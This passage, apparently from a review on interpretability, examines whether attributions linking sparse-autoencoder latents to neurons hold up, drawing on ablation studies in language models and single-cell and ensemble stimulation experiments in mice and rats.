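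A simpler check is to fit the model several times to the same recording, as in the studies of separately trained SAEs. Van der Plas and colleagues trained five models per fish to map connections, but they averaged the links between regions across models. Models could have very similar links between regions and still assign individual cells to different assemblies.

Light from one cell can spill into the image of the next, which can make a latent seem to drive more neurons than it does. Suppose a latent drives one neuron with a weight of 1, and ten neighbours each pick up 20 percent of that neuron's signal. The latent then appears to have ten further weights of 0.2. Its effective number of neurons rises from 1 to 1.9, and the count of non-zero weights rises from 1 to 11.

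Contamination from spilled light makes nearby cells look more alike, so it could exaggerate how compact the zebrafish assemblies are. This is a particular concern in the optic tectum, a visual area where the assemblies form dense balls of adjacent cells. The researchers reduced the risk by using a protein that glows only in the cell nucleus, which leaves dark gaps between neighbours. Contamination also can't explain assemblies whose members lie far apart, such as one that follows a known pathway from the habenula deep into the midbrain.

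Electrodes have a similar problem, because one electrode often picks up several cells. Researchers separate the cells by the shape of their spikes, and sometimes mistake two cells for one. If one of them responds to faces and the other to buildings, they appear in the data as a single neuron with mixed selectivity. The opposite mistake, splitting one cell into two, makes a latent that depends on one neuron appear to depend on two.

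## Do interventions on single neurons confirm attributions?

An attribution score predicts what would happen if a neuron's activity changed. Researchers have confirmed these predictions for some neurons with high scores and for some small groups of neurons. But in both language models and brains, a typical neuron has so little effect on its own that most experiments can't show whether its score is right.

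### What an attribution predicts

Some scores explicitly estimate the effect of an intervention. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient times input, with a baseline of zero, to estimate how zeroing a neuron would change the probability that a language model gives to an output. Ablating every neuron is too slow, so researchers usually ablate only those with the highest scores. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) did this to find neurons that affect whether a model gets stuck repeating itself. This test can identify scores that are too high, but it misses neurons that matter and scored low, for example because the output has reached a ceiling and the derivative is zero.

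The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) already determines how changing any of its input neurons affects each latent, so these effects need no experimental test. Interventions are informative when other layers lie between the neuron and the latent, when the question is about the network's output, or when the neurons are cells in a brain.

### Selective units and important units

An older line of work tested a simpler prediction, that the units with the clearest preferences matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the selectivity of units in image classifiers:

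selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active only for dogs and 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class.

They then set units to zero and measured the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

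*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. If a classifier has 100 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy on only one of them, from 90 to 40 percent, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The paper found that removing one unit often significantly lowered accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. This result is more relevant to tracing latents, because a latent usually represents something specific.

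Redundancy is another reason for caution. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that removing one unit at a time may explain why studies of selectivity disagreed. When researchers removed many units together, selectivity seemed to be beneficial.

### Which value should replace a neuron's activity?

Morcos and colleagues also found that the damage depends on the replacement value. In their networks for small photographs, fixing units at their average activity did more harm than setting them to zero, possibly because many units in such networks are usually silent. A unit that is silent for nine images and has an activity of 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Zero would be an unusual value for a unit that is rarely silent.

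Setting a neuron to a common value, or to its average, can still produce a combination of activations that never occurs in the network, as in the Shapley value example where only one of two identical neurons was active. Any resulting damage shows how the network handles that combination rather than what the neuron normally does.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacement values on a common scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. If a neuron has activity a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, a replacement value v has the dose

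λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the activity from the partner statement. For two pairs of statements and a neuron whose average activity is 2, the doses would be:

| Replacement | Dose if a = 3 and a′ = 1 | Dose if a = 3 and a′ = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Average activity | 0 | −4 |
| Activity on the partner statement | −1 | −1 |
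| Zero | −2 | −14 |

Zeroing a neuron or setting it to its average is therefore a different experiment for each pair. A large dose means that the change is much larger than the difference between the two statements, though the resulting activity isn't necessarily abnormal, since the neuron may often be at zero on other texts. Using the partner's activity avoids such an oversized change, but it ignores whatever the neuron contributes equally to both statements.

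### Compensation after damage

Removing part of a language model often does less harm than its contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have taught a model to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, though it was imperfect and noisy. Part of the compensation came from a small set of neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

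Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units don't react to damage. Suppose neuron a has an activity of 1 and adds 1 to the output, while neuron b always subtracts 0.6 times a's activity. Removing a lowers the output by only 0.4, because b loses the signal it was opposing and stops subtracting 0.6. This can look as if b has repaired some of the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call units like b counterweights.

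To test this idea, they varied the dose of the one or two neurons that most affected each model's verdict. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict, and described the contribution with a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

For a counterweight, γ is negative. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would instead show a flat line followed by a rise. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

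This is good evidence that most of the compensation on this task was present before anything was removed. Derivatives through the whole network include such counterweights. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to a is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which matches the effect of removing a. If b instead computed max(0, 0.6 − a) and added the result to the output, the derivative would be 1 while the effect of removal would still be 0.4. So if Ahmad and colleagues are right, gradient scores should be more reliable. However, they studied only true-or-false verdicts in these four models, plus one task in GPT-2 Small, where seven attention heads behaved like counterweights.

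### From one neuron to a hundred

A single neuron can sometimes have a large effect. In Llama 3 8B, Ahmad and colleagues swapped one neuron's activity between true and false statements, which reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct verdict by 53 percent. In the other three models, doing the same with two neurons reduced it by 54 to 57 percent.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these neurons carry more than half of the effect, but this probably overstates their share. A swap replaces the signal for "true" with the signal for "false" instead of removing it, so swapping a neuron that alone determined the verdict would reverse the margin, a change of 200 percent. If the effects are roughly linear, the Llama neuron accounts for about a quarter of the verdict, which is still remarkable for one neuron among hundreds of thousands.

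They had chosen the candidates by the words that each unit's output weights promote or suppress, such as "true" or "false". These labels were a poor guide to a unit's role, since other units with equally clear labels had no effect on the verdict or worked against it. The weights were better at predicting the strength of the interactions, as γ tended to be larger for units whose input weights aligned more closely with the output of the main neurons (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

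Typical neurons are much harder to test. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its loss on the reasoning steps for school maths problems. The median neuron changed the loss by 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. Mishra also ranked neurons, and groups of neurons, by their effects on two separate halves of the data:

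| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The ranking of single neurons was essentially noise, so it could neither confirm nor refute an attribution. Effects were reproducible only in groups of about 100 neurons.

Mishra then compared the effects of 50 such groups with the sums of their members' separate effects. The group effect and the sum had opposite signs in 90 percent of groups, which Mishra takes as evidence that the effects of single neurons cancel out. This may be right, but a shared measurement error could produce the same pattern. If the measured loss of the intact model is slightly too high, each of the 100 differences is too low by that amount, and their sum is too low by 100 times as much. All 50 sums were negative, which fits this explanation.

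The results for the two kinds of neuron don't conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues looked for the strongest neurons and measured their effect on one word, while Mishra measured the effect of typical neurons on the average loss over long passages.

The choice of which output to measure can matter as much as the choice of neurons. When a model has already stated its answer in its reasoning, it can copy that answer, so removing an attention head barely affects the loss on the final answer. Mishra removed the heads that seemed least important by this measure. In two small models, accuracy was 28 and 32 percentage points lower than when Mishra ranked the heads by their effect on the reasoning itself.

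### Changing the model or changing the brain

To test a claim about a language model directly, researchers can change a neuron and run the rest of the network, as in the Llama experiment on state capitals. With brain recordings, they can change the neuron's recorded activity and rerun the fitted model, or they can change the cell itself. Only changing the cell tests a claim about the brain. Freeman and colleagues ablated SAE latents in a model of mouse vision, so their experiment tested the model but not the mouse brain.

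Changing a cell's activity doesn't always confirm an attribution either. In the four-neuron example, silencing cell 2 can raise latent 1 from 2 to 3, as the encoder weights predict, but the factor s is still 2. The latent changes only because the silenced cell is one of the encoder's inputs. A convincing test has to measure other cells or the animal's behaviour.

### Stimulating one cell

*Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) describes a well-known 2008 experiment in which researchers trained rats to report weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They then used a glass pipette to make a single cell fire about 14 times. This induced a response in about 5 percent of trials on average. Stimulating inhibitory cells had stronger and more variable effects than stimulating excitatory ones.

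In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) tested whether stimulating a single cell could help rats detect a faint touch on a whisker. Stimulating most excitatory cells made no difference, but stimulating one of the few deep-layer cells that responded strongly to whisker touch improved detection. Among excitatory cells, a strong response to touch therefore went with a larger effect on behaviour. But stimulating inhibitory cells also improved detection, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

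Knauer and Stüttgen's own experiment shows why such effects are hard to trace through a network. They stimulated 17 cells in two anaesthetised rats while recording 630 units nearby. The firing rates of 50 units changed significantly, but about 32 would have done so by chance. They estimate that an experiment would need roughly 400 trials to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected.

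In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1* (2019), Chettih and Harvey used light to stimulate 518 cells, one at a time, in the visual cortex of awake mice watching faint drifting stripes. Each stimulation added about six spikes, which kept the cell's activity within its natural range. As a control, they also aimed the light at places without a light-sensitive cell.

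Across 153,689 pairs of cells, stimulating one cell changed the other's activity by about 2.1 percent of its normal variation between trials. The researchers repeated each test 150 to 200 times, but the signal from a single pair would equal the noise only after about 2,500 repeats. The experiment therefore can't reliably identify which cells affect which.

By pooling their data over many pairs of cells, the researchers found that, in general, cells with similar visual preferences suppressed each other more than cells with different preferences did. A latent that groups similarly tuned cells may describe their shared activity well, but that doesn't mean activating one cell raises the activity of the rest.

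### Stimulating chosen groups

With holographic stimulation, experimenters can shine light on several chosen cells at once. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) fitted a statistical model to recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had learned a task, and used it to predict which cells could activate a whole ensemble. According to *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, stimulating these cells reactivated the ensemble and improved the animals' performance or even produced the learned behaviour without a visual stimulus. *The emergence of molecular systems neuroscience* reports that as few as two neurons could be enough.

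This supports the model's predictions about real cells, whereas an ablation inside the model would not. Other groups, including Marshel and colleagues (2019), instead chose cells by their average activity during a task. In such experiments, activating 10 to 30 cells at once also activated other neurons.

A change in behaviour doesn't always show that the stimulated cells normally represent anything in particular. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice learned to report the activation of arbitrary groups of cells. They could detect about 14 active cells, a threshold that fell with practice, and their performance stopped improving at about 37. This is a concern for the 2008 experiment, in which the rats had learned to report electrical stimulation, but less of a concern when animals learn a task with ordinary visual stimuli.

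Newer experiments suggest that we can't predict the effect of a group by adding up the effects of single cells. In *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) stimulated groups of 1 to 16 cells in the visual cortex of awake mice. The response of the surrounding network grew roughly as the number of added spikes to the power of 0.285, so sixteen times as many spikes would produce only about 2.2 times the response. Cells that fired together did not suddenly have an extra effect at any group size. Even so, larger groups were easier to identify from the activity of the surrounding cells.

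*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* tested more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned cells in 15 mice and found that groups of different sizes had opposite effects on the surrounding network. Chettih and Harvey's rule for single cells may not hold for groups.

The choice of cells matters too. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* examined cells that respond to illusory contours, which are edges that viewers perceive where none are drawn. Stimulating these cells briefly activated other neurons that respond to the same image, and then the surrounding population became less active on average. Measuring only the average activity over a long period would have missed the initial activation.

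*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a test closer to checking a latent. The researchers trained a decoder only on responses to striped images, and it could then classify activity they evoked purely by stimulating similarly tuned cells. Such a result is most convincing if the decoder doesn't read the stimulated cells.

### A direct test of a latent's neuron list

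Suppose a sparse model gives a latent weight on 20 of 1,000 recorded cells. A direct test of this list could have four steps:

1. Fit the model several times and check that the same 20 cells appear each time.
2. Stimulate five of them within their natural range of activity, and measure whether the other 15 respond.
3. Repeat the test with five cells from another latent's list, and with five unlisted cells whose activity correlates equally strongly with the latent.
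4. Give the fitted model the same input and compare its predictions with the recording.

The unlisted cells with equally strong correlations are important for testing whether the sparse list adds anything to a simple list of correlated cells. The choice of weights used to make the list also matters. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* selected cells for stimulation by their weights in a classifier that distinguishes pushing from pulling. These weights correspond to encoder weights, so they can also select cells that only cancel noise.

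A negative result wouldn't necessarily prove the list wrong. In the four-neuron example, s drives neurons 1 and 3. If these two neurons don't affect each other, stimulating neuron 3 won't change neuron 1's activity, even though both belong on a list of neurons that s drives. To test that kind of list, an experimenter has to change s itself, for example by changing what the animal sees.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this full test on a sparse latent. The closest experiment is probably in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024). They modelled the activity of hypothalamus cells in mice watching other mice fight, using latents that change over time according to learned rules. One latent changed slowly and may track the intensity of an aggressive state, while another responded quickly and briefly.

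In each of eight mice, they chose five cells that had large weights on the slow latent and responded reliably to light. They stimulated these cells in two-second pulses with 20-second pauses between them. The slow latent rose further with each pulse up to the third and didn't return to its starting level in between. The fitted model responded similarly to the same input. Stimulating five cells with large weights on the fast latent caused only brief responses, and stimulating randomly chosen cells with no weight on either latent affected neither latent.

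Some rise in the slow latent was inevitable, because the model computes it from the cells that the researchers stimulated. But the build-up also appeared in other cells with weight on the slow latent that were more than 50 micrometres from any stimulated cell. This is strong evidence that the cells with the largest weights influence the rest of the group. It is much weaker evidence of where the list should end, because the researchers didn't compare cells with small weights to unlisted cells with equally strong correlations.
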